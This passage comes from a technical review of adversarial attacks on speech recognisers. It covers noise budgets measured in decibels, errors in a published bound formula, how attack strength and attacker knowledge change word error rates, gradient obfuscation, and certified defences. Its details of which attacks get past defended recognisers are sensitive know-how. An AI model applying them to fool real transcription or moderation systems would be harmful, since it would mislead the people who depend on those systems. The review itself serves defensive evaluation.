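Two attacks with the same bound can also use different amounts of it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a June 2026 comparison of several attacks, ran PGD and a variant called MI-FGSM with a bound of 0.02, the same step size and 50 steps. MI-FGSM carries part of each step's direction into the next. On NISQA, an automatic measure of speech quality, clean speech scored 3.71, PGD's output 3.09 and MI-FGSM's 2.52. MI-FGSM also raised the WER of an undefended Whisper model to 77.7%, compared with 61.1% for PGD.

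The step size probably explains some of this. Each step was 1/25 of the bound, so a sample reached the bound only if it took at least 25 more steps in one direction than in the other (own calculation, assuming the attack started from the clean recording). Plain PGD can reverse direction from step to step, while momentum keeps a sample moving the same way. MI-FGSM therefore probably produced louder noise under the same bound. If so, part of its advantage came from using more of the noise budget rather than from choosing better directions.

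Nafez and colleagues gave all their comparison attacks the same 27 dB limit and concluded that this compared them at "equal perturbation energy". The limit ensured only that no attack was louder than 27 dB. One of the attacks, adapted from a method by Carlini and Wagner, penalises energy while it searches, so its noise could easily have been quieter than PGD's.

Sometimes a larger budget makes no difference. In the *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* from Armory, a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, untargeted PGD raised the WER of the recogniser DeepSpeech2 from 10% to 33% at 40 dB and to 46% at 30 dB. At 20 dB, with ten times as much energy available, the WER was still 46%. Either the attack did not use the larger budget or the extra noise did not raise the WER further.

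Olivier and Raj had also attacked an undefended DeepSpeech2 model with PGD on 100 recordings, and the model's WER at 30 dB was 89%. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model and different attack settings, but the same nominal budget on the same kind of recogniser gave WERs 43 points apart. That is more than the difference between many of the defences in that study. Publishing the SNR that each attack reached, alongside the limit, would show how much of such a gap comes from differences in the noise itself.

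### Turning decibels into a bound

To turn an SNR into a max-norm bound for each recording, Olivier and Raj gave this formula in their 2021 paper on smoothing:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\|x\|_2}{10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}}$$

The numerator is the norm of the whole recording, so the formula gives the largest norm that the whole perturbation may have. It does not give the largest change to a single sample. Since a perturbation that moves all $n$ samples by $\epsilon$ has a norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, the right side needs to be divided by $\sqrt{n}$:

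$$\epsilon=\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}\;10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}}$$

Read literally, the printed formula therefore makes the bound too large by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For a ten-second recording at 16,000 samples a second, $n$ is 160,000 and the factor is 400, or 52 dB (own calculation). The error would grow with the length of the recording, from 45 dB for two seconds to 57 dB for 30 seconds, so longer recordings would get a looser limit.

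Suppose a ten-second recording has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. Its norm is $0.05\times400=20$. At 25 dB, the printed formula gives a bound of about 1.12, although the samples only range from −1 to 1. The corrected formula gives 0.0028 (own calculation). A bound of 1.12 would let an attacker replace almost the whole recording, and no defence could be expected to recover the words.

The published results make it unlikely that Olivier and Raj ran the attack this way and let it use the full bound. Their smoothing defences still got about 40% of the words right at 25 dB, and the WER rose steadily as the budget grew. The formula for a PGD step on the same page is also wrong, because it adds the loss where it should add the gradient of the loss. The missing $\sqrt{n}$ may be a mistake in the text too, and not in the experiment. Olivier and Raj say in *smoothingASR*, the guide to their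 released code, that they ran the experiments with Armory, but the guide doesn't give the conversion. We can't tell from the printed formula alone what bound the attack had.

If the experiment did contain the error, the paper's ranking of the defences could still be informative, because every defence was tested under the same rule on the same recordings. But the decibel labels would be wrong, so nobody could compare the results at "25 dB" with those of another paper.

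The formula itself is correct for an energy limit. In their 2022 comparison of attacks, the same researchers used it for that purpose and set the max-norm bound separately, as a plain number. Nafez and colleagues use a max-norm bound and start from the mean power of the recording, $P(x)=\|x\|_2^2/n$, which already includes the division by $n$:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{27/10}}}$$

This guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB for a recording of any length. Training used the same formula with a limit of 22 dB, so the models trained on noise with up to about three times the energy allowed in the test. Standard adversarial training had the same training budget as TransferBreaker, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect.

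### Where in the recording the noise falls

Even a correct conversion averages over the whole recording, including pauses, which lower the mean power. If someone talks for six seconds of a 12-second recording and is silent for the other six, steady noise 27 dB below the recording's average level is 30 dB below the speech, and nothing masks it during the silence. Cutting out the silence would double the mean power and so allow noise 3 dB louder, although the spoken words would be the same (own calculation).

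An attacker can also disturb only part of a recording, as Xie and colleagues did with their three-second windows. If the speech energy is even, the SNR over the whole recording follows from the SNR in the window:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{whole}}=\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{window}}+10\log_{10}\frac{T}{w}$$

where $T$ is the length of the recording and $w$ the length of the window. Noise at 20 dB within a three-second window of a 12-second recording has an SNR of about 26 dB over the whole. In a recording of 5.3 seconds, the average length on Common Voice, the same noise comes to 22.5 dB (own calculation). If the speaker happened to be loudest during the window, the figure for the whole recording would be lower.

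A paper that measures SNR in the window and one that measures it over the whole recording could therefore report figures 6 dB apart for the same noise. The effect of a limit on the whole recording also depends on its form. Under an energy limit of 27 dB, an attacker who disturbs only a quarter of the recording can lower the SNR there to 21 dB. Under the corresponding max-norm bound, the SNR in that quarter has to stay at 27 dB, which gives 33 dB over the whole recording (own calculation).

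The muting attack of Raina and colleagues puts all its sound before the speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used a version that lasted 0.64 seconds and had an amplitude of at most 0.02. Averaged over a 12-second recording of medium loudness, even a sound at that full amplitude would give an SNR of nearly 21 dB (own calculation). But a listener would hear it on its own, with no speech to cover it. The attack still had the best automatic quality scores of any attack in the paper, probably because it left most of each recording untouched.

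Noise in pauses seems to contribute little to the damage. SAGO, one of the attacks that Nafez and colleagues tried, concentrates its noise on speech. Against TransferBreaker, it produced a WER 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than their usual attack did, across all six combinations of language and model (own count). The attacks may differ in other ways too, and the paper doesn't give the SNR each one reached. But if SAGO left the pauses mostly clean, it did at least as much harm without the noise that listeners notice most easily.

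### How loud and how audible

People hear a sound less well when a louder one is close to it in time and pitch. This is called auditory masking, and it is why a hiss that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible during a vowel. MP3 compression uses the same effect to determine which detail to discard.

Some attacks use a model of masking in place of a single noise limit. They divide the recording into short time frames $\tau$ and frequency bands $\omega$, estimate a threshold $\theta_{\tau,\omega}$ for each combination from the original sound, and require

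$$\mathrm{PSD}(\delta)_{\tau,\omega}\le\theta_{\tau,\omega}$$

where PSD, the power spectral density, measures the noise power in that frame and band. The noise may be fairly strong where the speech is strong and must be very weak elsewhere. Two perturbations with the same total energy can therefore lie on opposite sides of the limit.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* compared a standard targeted attack with an extended version that uses masking. The two had almost identical success, and their SNRs differed by at most 3 dB. Olivier and Raj had already left the masked version out of their results in 2021 because it changes how the noise sounds rather than how much of it there is. That omission makes sense in a study of error rates at a fixed SNR, but SNR doesn't measure how the noise sounds, which is what the masked attack was designed to improve.

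Papers disagree about the SNR at which noise becomes hard to hear:

| Source | SNR | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj, 2021 | above 20 to 25 dB | typically hard to perceive |
| *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* | 20 dB | acceptable, does not disturb comprehension |
| *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* | 30 to 40 dB | imperceptible |
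| Nafez and colleagues | at least 27 dB | nearly imperceptible |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, noise has 100 times the energy it has at 40 dB, so the highest and lowest of these figures describe very different sounds. The first three come from the same two researchers, who called their 2022 thresholds approximate because human hearing does not follow such measures closely. Noise at 27 dB is inaudible by one of their estimates and audible by the other.

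The speech that Nafez and colleagues attacked scored 0.97 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility. It did less well on PESQ, which estimates how good speech sounds on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5, scoring 3.0. The researchers describe this as fair to good and attribute the loss of quality mainly to the hiss in the pauses.

A listener can understand every word of a recording and still hear a hiss behind it. The high STOI score is therefore weak evidence that nobody would notice the attack, and the PESQ score suggests that an attentive listener might. Audible noise may not matter to an uploader evading a moderation filter, but it could expose an attacker who alters another person's recording.

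Listening tests give more direct evidence. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that remove background noise from speech. They started from the masking thresholds used in earlier attacks on speech recognisers, but lowered each one by 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the energy, because listeners had detected some of those attacks even though the noise was below the thresholds. They also allowed for the fact that a loud sound can hide a quieter one just before or after it.

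Their first test used the ABX method, in which a person hears two different recordings, A and B, and then decides which one a third recording, X, matches. Someone who can't hear the difference will be right about half the time. The researchers found the noise generally imperceptible, though this varied somewhat between participants and recordings. In a separate small study, audio and multimedia experts tried to transcribe the output of three of the attacked models and confirmed that it was unintelligible.

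The attack targeted denoisers, and a recogniser might need stronger or weaker noise. But the experiment shows that noise most people don't notice can still do severe damage. It also shows that the usual masking thresholds need a safety margin, so two attacks that both count as "masked" may have quite different budgets. Researchers who base an evaluation on masking need to state the margin, just as they need to state the SNR when they base it on energy.

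### Attacks that do not add noise

Any altered recording can be written as the original plus a difference, so it always has an SNR. That SNR is much less informative when the attack does something other than add noise. For example, Schwarzer and colleagues note that shifting speech by a few milliseconds can produce a very large squared difference with almost no loss of intelligibility. If the shifted and original recordings were uncorrelated, the difference would have twice the energy of the speech, giving an SNR of −3 dB (own calculation), although a listener would hear the same sentence.

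The Kenansville attack deletes the weakest frequency components of a recording, which people tend to need less than recognisers do. The "noise" in its SNR is therefore the sound it removes. In Armory's results on 1,000 recordings, it raised the WER from 10% to 11% at 30 dB and to 27% at 20 dB, while PGD reached 46% at both levels. The 2022 comparison also found little effect above 20 dB, and listeners could easily detect the stronger versions.

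Kenansville needs no access to a recogniser and no gradient calculations, so attackers with fewer resources can use it. These figures therefore do not make it just a weak version of PGD. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* also notes that the attack's original evaluation used a different measure of distortion and poorer recordings, on which it may work better. Attacks at the same SNR can differ in the knowledge they require as well as in the kind of sound they produce.

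*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that generates the speech anew. An encoder first turns the recording into a sequence of features, which are numbers that describe how the speech sounds. The attack changes these features slightly, and a vocoder, a model that produces sound from such descriptions, turns them back into audio. If $E$ is the encoder and $V$ the vocoder, then

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V(E(x)+\delta),\qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|}\le 0.1$$

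leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The limit allows the features to change by up to a tenth of their total size. In decibels a ratio of 0.1 would be 20 dB, but this describes a change in the features and has no fixed relation to the loudness of anything in the recording.

The researchers computed all their attacks on an undefended Whisper-small model and then tested the recordings on defended versions of it. These are the WERs for English speech, with one of the four adversarially trained versions in the middle column:

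| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Generative purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.4% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped PGD but lowered the WER on resynthesised speech by only four points. On Mandarin, the character error rates after the same training were 15.1% for PGD and 66.6% for resynthesis. The defence evidently protected mostly against the kind of disturbance it was meant for.

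VMI-FGSM, another variant of PGD, is a better comparison than PGD itself. It adds noise to the waveform in the usual way, and it did more damage than resynthesis to the undefended model. Against the four adversarially trained versions, resynthesis led VMI-FGSM by an average of 36 points. That gap is large, but it is only a little over half the 63-point gap between resynthesis and PGD in the middle column.

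Regenerating the speech with the vocoder accounts for about two points of the increase in WER at most, and the deliberate changes to the features account for nearly all the rest. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that aims to mislead the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, against 4.8% for the original recordings. They do not give the corresponding figure for the adversarially trained models, which could be more sensitive to regenerated speech, though a difference large enough to explain the 71.3% seems unlikely.

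Ten volunteers also compared clean and attacked recordings, and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard attacked recordings without the clean versions, they found no significant distortion in 92%. Their transcripts of the attacked speech had a WER of 5.5%, which is good evidence that it was still intelligible. The evidence that the changes are inaudible is weaker, because whether people report a difference depends on how ready they are to say yes. An ABX test largely avoids this problem. The paper also gives no results for pairs of identical recordings, or for listeners comparing PGD's output with clean speech.

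The researchers gave up on equal norms, which they consider "not meaningful" for comparing such different attacks. They tried several strengths of each attack, discarded any setting that scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic quality measures, and chose the remaining setting that did the most damage to the undefended model. This is sensible, since a limit on quality can apply to both added noise and regenerated speech.

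In practice, the attacks didn't end up at equal quality. On NISQA, resynthesised speech scored 3.53 and PGD 3.09, while VMI-FGSM was close to the quality limit at 2.52. Resynthesis therefore sounded better, at least by this measure, and also did more damage to the defended models. PGD could have been louder within the quality limit, but the researchers tried no bound above 0.02, so its 8.7% may understate what it could have achieved. However, if its noise came near that bound on speech of medium loudness, it was already far louder than the 27 dB of the TransferBreaker tests.

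When a recording is played through a loudspeaker, the room and the microphone also change both the speech and the perturbation, so a limit on the digital file doesn't describe what reaches the recogniser. In a small test with 100 sentences from three speakers, researchers played the resynthesised speech aloud and recorded it with smartphones. The WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech that went through the same process.

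All the attacks in Nafez and colleagues' comparison add noise to the waveform, so TransferBreaker's average WER of 27.8% does not measure how it would handle resynthesised speech. The feature attack would need a separate test, with its own limit and preferably with listeners, because a one-tenth change in the features has no equivalent in decibels.

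## How the strength of the attack changes the result

Giving two defences equal noise budgets makes the comparison fair only if the attack finds most of the damage that each budget allows. Write $W^*(b)$ for the highest WER that any perturbation within budget $b$ could cause. An attack tries a few of those perturbations and keeps one, so the measured rate obeys

$$\hat W(b)\le W^*(b)$$

The WER measured under attack is a lower bound on the possible damage, because the attack may not find the worst perturbation in the budget. If an attack raises the WER to 25%, the worst perturbation raises it to at least 25% and possibly much higher. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is, especially if the defence makes the attacker's search difficult. PGD can also miss the worst perturbation because it searches for a high loss, and the perturbation with the highest loss does not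 necessarily cause the most word errors.

The worst-case WER, $W^*$, cannot fall when the attacker's budget or knowledge grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and an attacker with full access to a model can use anything that a less informed attacker would have tried. If the measured WER falls, the stronger attacker's search missed a more damaging perturbation. For example, Xie and colleagues' live attack did more damage than a PGD run they had meant as its upper bound, so that run was some way short of the worst case.

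### Seven small steps and one large one

The 2021 study by Żelasko and colleagues fails a check of this kind. They trained two recognisers, the CTC model DeepSpeech2 and an encoder-decoder Transformer from the Espresso toolkit, on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training speech. They attacked both at five max-norm bounds between 0.0001 and 0.2, using seven-step PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates the gradient once and moves every sample by the full bound.

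Their main defences were randomized smoothing and a vocoder. The vocoder rebuilds the waveform from the energy in each frequency band, in the hope that the perturbation will not survive. The researchers also trained some versions of the recognisers on noisy speech. At a bound of 0.01, the WERs were:

| Recogniser and defence | Clean | Single step | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, no defence | 10.9% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
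| DeepSpeech2, smoothing and noisy training | 14.7% | 69.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepSpeech2, vocoder | 14.1% | 73.8% | 38.4% |
| DeepSpeech2, vocoder and noisy training | 17.0% | 34.0% | 32.1% |
| Transformer, no defence | 4.4% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| Transformer, smoothing and noisy training | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| Transformer, vocoder | 5.3% | 11.2% | 19.6% |
| Transformer, vocoder and noisy training | 5.2% | 7.7% | 7.4% |

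At a bound of 0.001, PGD raised the undefended DeepSpeech2's WER to 46.4% but the Transformer's to only 7.9%. At bounds of 0.1 and above, no combination of recogniser and defence kept the WER below 70%.

On the undefended Transformer, PGD did much less damage than the single step, which produced a WER of 65.3%. Both attacks had the same bound, so the worst possible WER was at least that high, and PGD's result was at least 43 points below it. The choice of attack also changes which defence has the lower WER. Under PGD, smoothing with noisy training gave the Transformer a lower WER than the vocoder alone (15.9% against 19.6%), but under the single step the vocoder did better (11.2% against 16.4%).

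Part of the explanation may be that PGD moved many samples less than the bound allowed. Each step was a fifth of the bound, so a sample could finish at the bound only if at least six of the seven steps went in the same direction (own calculation). The single-step attack moved every sample by the full bound by design.

The training method seems to matter too. The Transformer's standard training included label smoothing. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained the model without it, the pattern reversed, with the WER falling from 65.3% to 22.2% under the single step and rising from 22.6% to 58.6% under PGD. Label smoothing therefore looks like an excellent defence if the model is tested only with PGD, but harmful if it is tested only with the single step. The worse of the two results is 65.3% with label smoothing and 58.6% without, so at this bound there is no good evidence that it helps. It may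 simply have made it harder for PGD to increase the loss.

Joshi and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed only the number of steps. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and ran PGD at a bound of 0.01 for seven steps and then for 500. All the defences in the table also added light random noise:

| Defence | 7 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| Denoiser | 40.6% | 94.1% |
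| Adversarial training of the recogniser | 40.4% | 68.8% |
| Adversarial training of denoiser and recogniser together | 12.2% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial training of the denoiser only, in front of the recogniser | 10.3% | 25.4% |

The last two defences look equally good after seven steps but are 37 points apart after 500. The denoiser and the adversarially trained recogniser are also almost level at first, but the denoiser gives hardly any benefit against the longer attack. The five rows stay in the same order, but the differences of 0.2 and 1.9 points after seven steps were too small to make that predictable. The best defence's 25.4% is only a lower bound on the word error rate an attack could cause. A curve that levelled off as the number of steps grew would be better evidence than the two endpoints, although it could also level off because PGD got stuck.

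### Attacks that take the defence into account

In the table of results for DeepSpeech2 and the Transformer, the attacker knew the recogniser's parameters but ignored the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues then let the attacker calculate gradients through the vocoder and the recogniser together. For DeepSpeech2 with noisy training, this raised the WER under PGD at 0.01 from 32.1% to 76.7%. The undefended model's WER was 97.5%, so the defence's apparent reduction in WER shrank from 65 percentage points to 21.

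At a bound of 0.001, the same change raised the WER from 31.4% to 44.2%. The undefended model's WER was 46.4%, so the defence lowered the WER under attack by about two points but raised the clean WER by more than six.

The researchers ran this test only on DeepSpeech2 because it would have taken too much computation on the Transformer. The Transformer's 7.4%, the best attacked WER in the table, was therefore measured against an attacker who ignores the vocoder. The attack was also the seven-step PGD, which had failed to reveal most of the possible damage to the undefended Transformer. For both reasons, the figure is an unreliable measure of the defence's strength.

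A stronger targeted attack used masked noise. When the attacker took the vocoder into account, the WER against the target phrase fell only from 102.4% to 93.0%, so the phrase still did not appear in the transcript. But the WER against the speaker's actual words rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, so the recogniser no longer transcribed the speaker correctly either.

### Why some defences mislead gradient attacks

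PGD uses the gradient to find more damaging perturbations, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing those perturbations. For example, a defence might round every sample to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a sample usually makes no difference after rounding, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change would alter the transcript. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. The usual correction is to treat the rounding as if it left the sample unchanged, but only when calculating the gradient.

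Random defences cause a different problem. Each time the recogniser runs, it adds fresh noise $\eta$, so each gradient describes the loss at a slightly different recording. Much of it reflects that one draw of noise and will be useless against the next. What the attacker needs is the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta_j,y)$$

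Averaging $m$ gradients divides their random part by $\sqrt m$. This makes a large difference in PGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the true gradient for a sample is a quarter of the size of its random fluctuation, a single gradient calculation gives the right sign about 60% of the time, and the average of 16 does so about 84% of the time (own calculation, assuming normally distributed fluctuations).

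Olivier and Raj used both corrections in 2021, following work by Athalye and colleagues on image classifiers. They criticised the earlier smoothing tests by Żelasko and colleagues for leaving such corrections out. To show the difference, they attacked one of their own smoothing defences with and without averaging:

| Gradients per step | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
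| 1 | 29% | 39% | 54% | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| 16, averaged | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% | 100% |

Averaging added two to seven points to the WER wherever the WER could still rise. This is much less than the 45 points that the vocoder lost, but more than the three-point gaps between the two crossing defences at 30 and 25 dB.

It is unclear which defence this was. The table's labels give the trained defence with σ = 0.02, while the text gives σ = 0.01. The averaged row matches neither of these in the paper's full results, but it is identical at all six budgets to the off-the-shelf defence with σ = 0.01, so it was most likely that one. The point about averaging holds whichever defence it was, but the table is not a reliable guide to how much a particular defence gained from obfuscation.

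The corrections also have limits. The researchers averaged 16 gradients and took 50 steps throughout, and more gradients or steps might have done more damage. They also describe the attack as raising the loss on single noisy runs, whereas the defence outputs a word-by-word vote over 16 runs.

Obfuscation is still a concern in recent work. When Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers in 2025, model size made little difference. The only protection they found came from obfuscated gradients in one denoiser, and they regard it as brittle. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) proposes a random defence for speech recognisers that varies the numerical precision of the calculations instead of adding noise to the speech. A fair test of this defence also needs an attack that accounts for the variation.

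### How much the attacker knows

TransferBreaker's average attacked WER of 27.8% comes from perturbations computed on public models. Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers who knew more. One knows the defence procedure and applies it to the public model to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the private recogniser. This attacker trains the surrogate on audiobook recordings, whereas the private model was trained on Common Voice. A better-informed attacker trains the surrogate on the private model's own training data, so the two models differ only in the random choices made during training. An attacker with full access computes the perturbations on the private model itself.

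The noise budget was 27 dB throughout. These are the WERs with TransferBreaker:

| Attacker has | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, XLSR | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Surrogate, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate, same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Full access | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

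The WER rises with the attacker's knowledge in every column, as expected. The largest increase comes from knowing the procedure. Moving from the public model to a surrogate trained on other data accounts for 54% to 63% of the total rise from the top row to the bottom (own calculation). Having the private training data adds only about 4.5 points.

The researchers have published their code, so a company that adopts the defence can hide its parameters but not the method. For Polish Whisper-medium, a cautious defender should therefore plan for a WER of about 44%, not 24%. The higher figure is still about half the 86.7% that the public-model attack caused after plain fine-tuning.

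TransferBreaker's lead over standard adversarial training shrinks in the same way. With noise from the public model, the lead on Polish Whisper-medium was about 20 points. Under the surrogate attack, the average WERs over six combinations of language and model were 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for standard adversarial training. With full access, the lead vanished:

| Full access | Standard adversarial training | TransferBreaker |
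|---|---|---|
| Polish, Whisper-medium | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Polish, XLSR | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Portuguese, Whisper-medium | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| Portuguese, XLSR | 61.6% | 61.0% |

These differences are too small to rank the two defences, especially without error bars. Nafez and colleagues present the near-equality as a success, since standard adversarial training is designed for exactly this attacker and TransferBreaker is not. That is reasonable, but it also means that the case for TransferBreaker depends on keeping the private model's parameters secret.

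The ranking of some training methods reverses when the attacker has full access. On Polish Whisper-medium, training only on perturbations from the public model, without TransferBreaker's other two parts, gave about half the WER of standard adversarial training under the public-model attack (22.4% against 44.0%). With full access, its WER was higher (65.8% against 57.0%). The same reversal occurred in all four combinations.

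Including blended perturbations in TransferBreaker's training raised its WER by 1.6 to 4.7 points against noise from the public model, but helped against better-informed attackers. Under the surrogate attack, removing them raised the WER by 10.7 to 16.5 points (own calculation). The small loss is therefore worth accepting if attackers are expected to know about the defence.

Fine-tuning on more data does not offer the same protection. In a separate test on recordings of the Polish parliament, increasing the private training data from 30 hours of speech to 1,000 lowered the WER under the public-model attack by only four or five points, to about 82%, even though the private models had diverged from the public ones.

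### Several attacks at one budget

Nafez and colleagues used a version of PGD with momentum and a step size that halves when the loss stops improving. To check that this was not a conveniently weak choice, they tried seven other attacks against TransferBreaker. All used the public models and the same 27 dB limit. These are the results for Whisper-medium:

| Attack | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
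| The researchers' PGD | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| Plain PGD, 1,000 steps | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| AutoAttack, adapted | 22.7% | 21.4% |
| SAGO | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| M-DI² | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| ILAP | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| The researchers' PGD with varied inputs | 26.0% | 24.9% |

AutoAttack is normally a set of four attacks, but two have no obvious equivalent for transcripts, so the version in the table combines the other two. M-DI² and the last attack in the table slightly alter the recording at every step, for example by shifting or filtering it, so that the perturbation depends less on one particular model. ILAP works on the recogniser's internal representation of the speech.

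The version with varied inputs produced a higher WER than the main attack in all six combinations of language and model, and plain PGD produced a higher WER than both on Portuguese with Whisper-medium. Choosing the strongest attack in each combination raises the average WER from 24.0% to 26.0% (own calculation). Choosing the strongest for each recording would raise it further, since different attacks may succeed on different recordings.

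Plain PGD ran for 1,000 steps, 20 times as many as the main attack, but did less damage in four of the six combinations. This is less surprising than it would be in a white-box test, because extra steps raise the loss on the public model and, beyond some point, may exploit details that the private model doesn't share.

Even so, these attacks change the WER much less than the attacker's knowledge does. On Whisper-medium, no attack beat the main one by more than 3.6 points, while full access added 33 points or more. Trying many algorithms against the public model gives a good idea of what an attacker with only that model can do, but almost none of what better-informed attackers can do.

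Stronger attacks can also raise the WER above the surrogate results. On Polish, the researchers ran an attack that targets weaknesses shared by six versions of the surrogate, saved at different points in its training. It needed about 12 times the computation and raised the WER by a further 1.9 to 2.3 points, to 46.4% on Whisper-medium. They did not run the full set of attacks against standard adversarial training, so the size of TransferBreaker's lead under the strongest attack is unknown. However, changes this small seem unlikely to eliminate a lead of about 20 points on Whisper-medium.

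### Guarantees in place of attacks

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage. It gives an upper bound on $W^*$, whereas an attack gives a lower bound, and it does not require a search for the worst perturbation. Randomized smoothing makes such proofs possible.

Olivier and Raj adapted a 2019 result for classifiers. Choose a sentence $s$ and a threshold $k$, and count a noisy run of the recogniser as a pass if its transcript has a WER below $k$ when scored against $s$. With smoothing noise $\eta$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, suppose that

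$$P\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\eta),s)<k\big]\ge p>\tfrac12$$

Then for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<R$,

$$P\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta+\eta),s)<k\big]>\tfrac12,\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. (The paper writes $R$ in a longer form that comes to the same thing.)

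The proof treats passing and failing as two classes. Adding $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise but leaves its shape unchanged. When $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy recordings with and without $\delta$ overlap heavily, which limits how far the chance of a pass can fall. In the worst case, that chance falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2=R$. The proof assumes nothing about the recogniser, so it also covers future attacks.

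The radius, however, is tiny. Take $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.9$, so that $R=0.01\times1.28=0.0128$. A ten-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 has a norm of 20. The guarantee then covers perturbations with an SNR of at least

$$20\log_{10}\frac{20}{0.0128}\approx 64\text{ dB}$$

If this noise were spread evenly over the recording, it would move each sample by about 0.00003, roughly the smallest step a 16-bit audio file can store (own calculation). The quietest attack in the 2021 tests, at 35 dB, had about 28 times that amplitude.

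More smoothing noise would enlarge the radius, but covering the 35 dB attack with the same $p$ would take a $\sigma$ of about 0.28, which is noise with some 30 times the energy of the speech (own calculation). No recogniser could be expected to transcribe that. The guarantee is also weaker for longer recordings, because the radius stays the same while the norm of the speech grows. Each doubling of the length raises the SNR of the guarantee by 3 dB.

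The defender also has to establish $p$ by running the recogniser many times. The table gives the best possible outcome for the same recording, when every run is a pass and the defender wants 99.9% confidence (own calculation):

| Noisy runs | Largest provable p | Radius | SNR covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.0038 | 74 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.0246 | 58 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.0320 | 56 dB |

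Olivier and Raj expected useful certificates to need tens of thousands of runs per sentence and did not attempt to compute certificates for their recognisers. Faster computers would shorten the computation but would not close the gap, because going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 gains only about 2 dB.

The proposition's guarantee is also weaker than a low average WER. More than half of the noisy runs stay below the threshold, but the others may be useless. With a threshold of 20% and each run's WER capped at 100%, the average could be almost 60% (own calculation). In normal use nobody has the reference transcript, so $s$ has to be the recogniser's own voted output. The certificate then shows that the transcript is stable, but the transcript may still be wrong.

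### Certificates since 2021

In the later *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) certify a limit on how far a structured output can move under any small perturbation, using a distance chosen by the defender. For transcripts, the number of word edits would be a natural distance. They mention audio-to-text systems as a possible use, but their experiments covered other outputs, such as sets and images.

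*STR-Cert* (2024) certifies CTC models that read text in images. For each frame, the method finds every character that a permitted perturbation could make the model output, then checks whether all combinations still reduce to the correct text. Passing this check would guarantee a transcript with no errors. Speech recognisers also use CTC, but their recordings have many frames, and one doubtful frame can make the check fail.

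*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts a model's written answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifies the class. The WER threshold similarly sorts results into pass and fail. For a platform that transcribes uploads to filter them, certifying the filter's decision could be more useful than certifying the WER, because many word errors don't change that decision.

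For audio, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certified models that identify who is speaking. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified models that recognise single spoken keywords and environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy runs per clip. The median certified radii in that paper correspond to 66–84 dB for keywords and 73–91 dB for environmental sounds. The guarantees therefore cover only very faint noise, even when the model chooses among 12 classes instead of writing a sentence.

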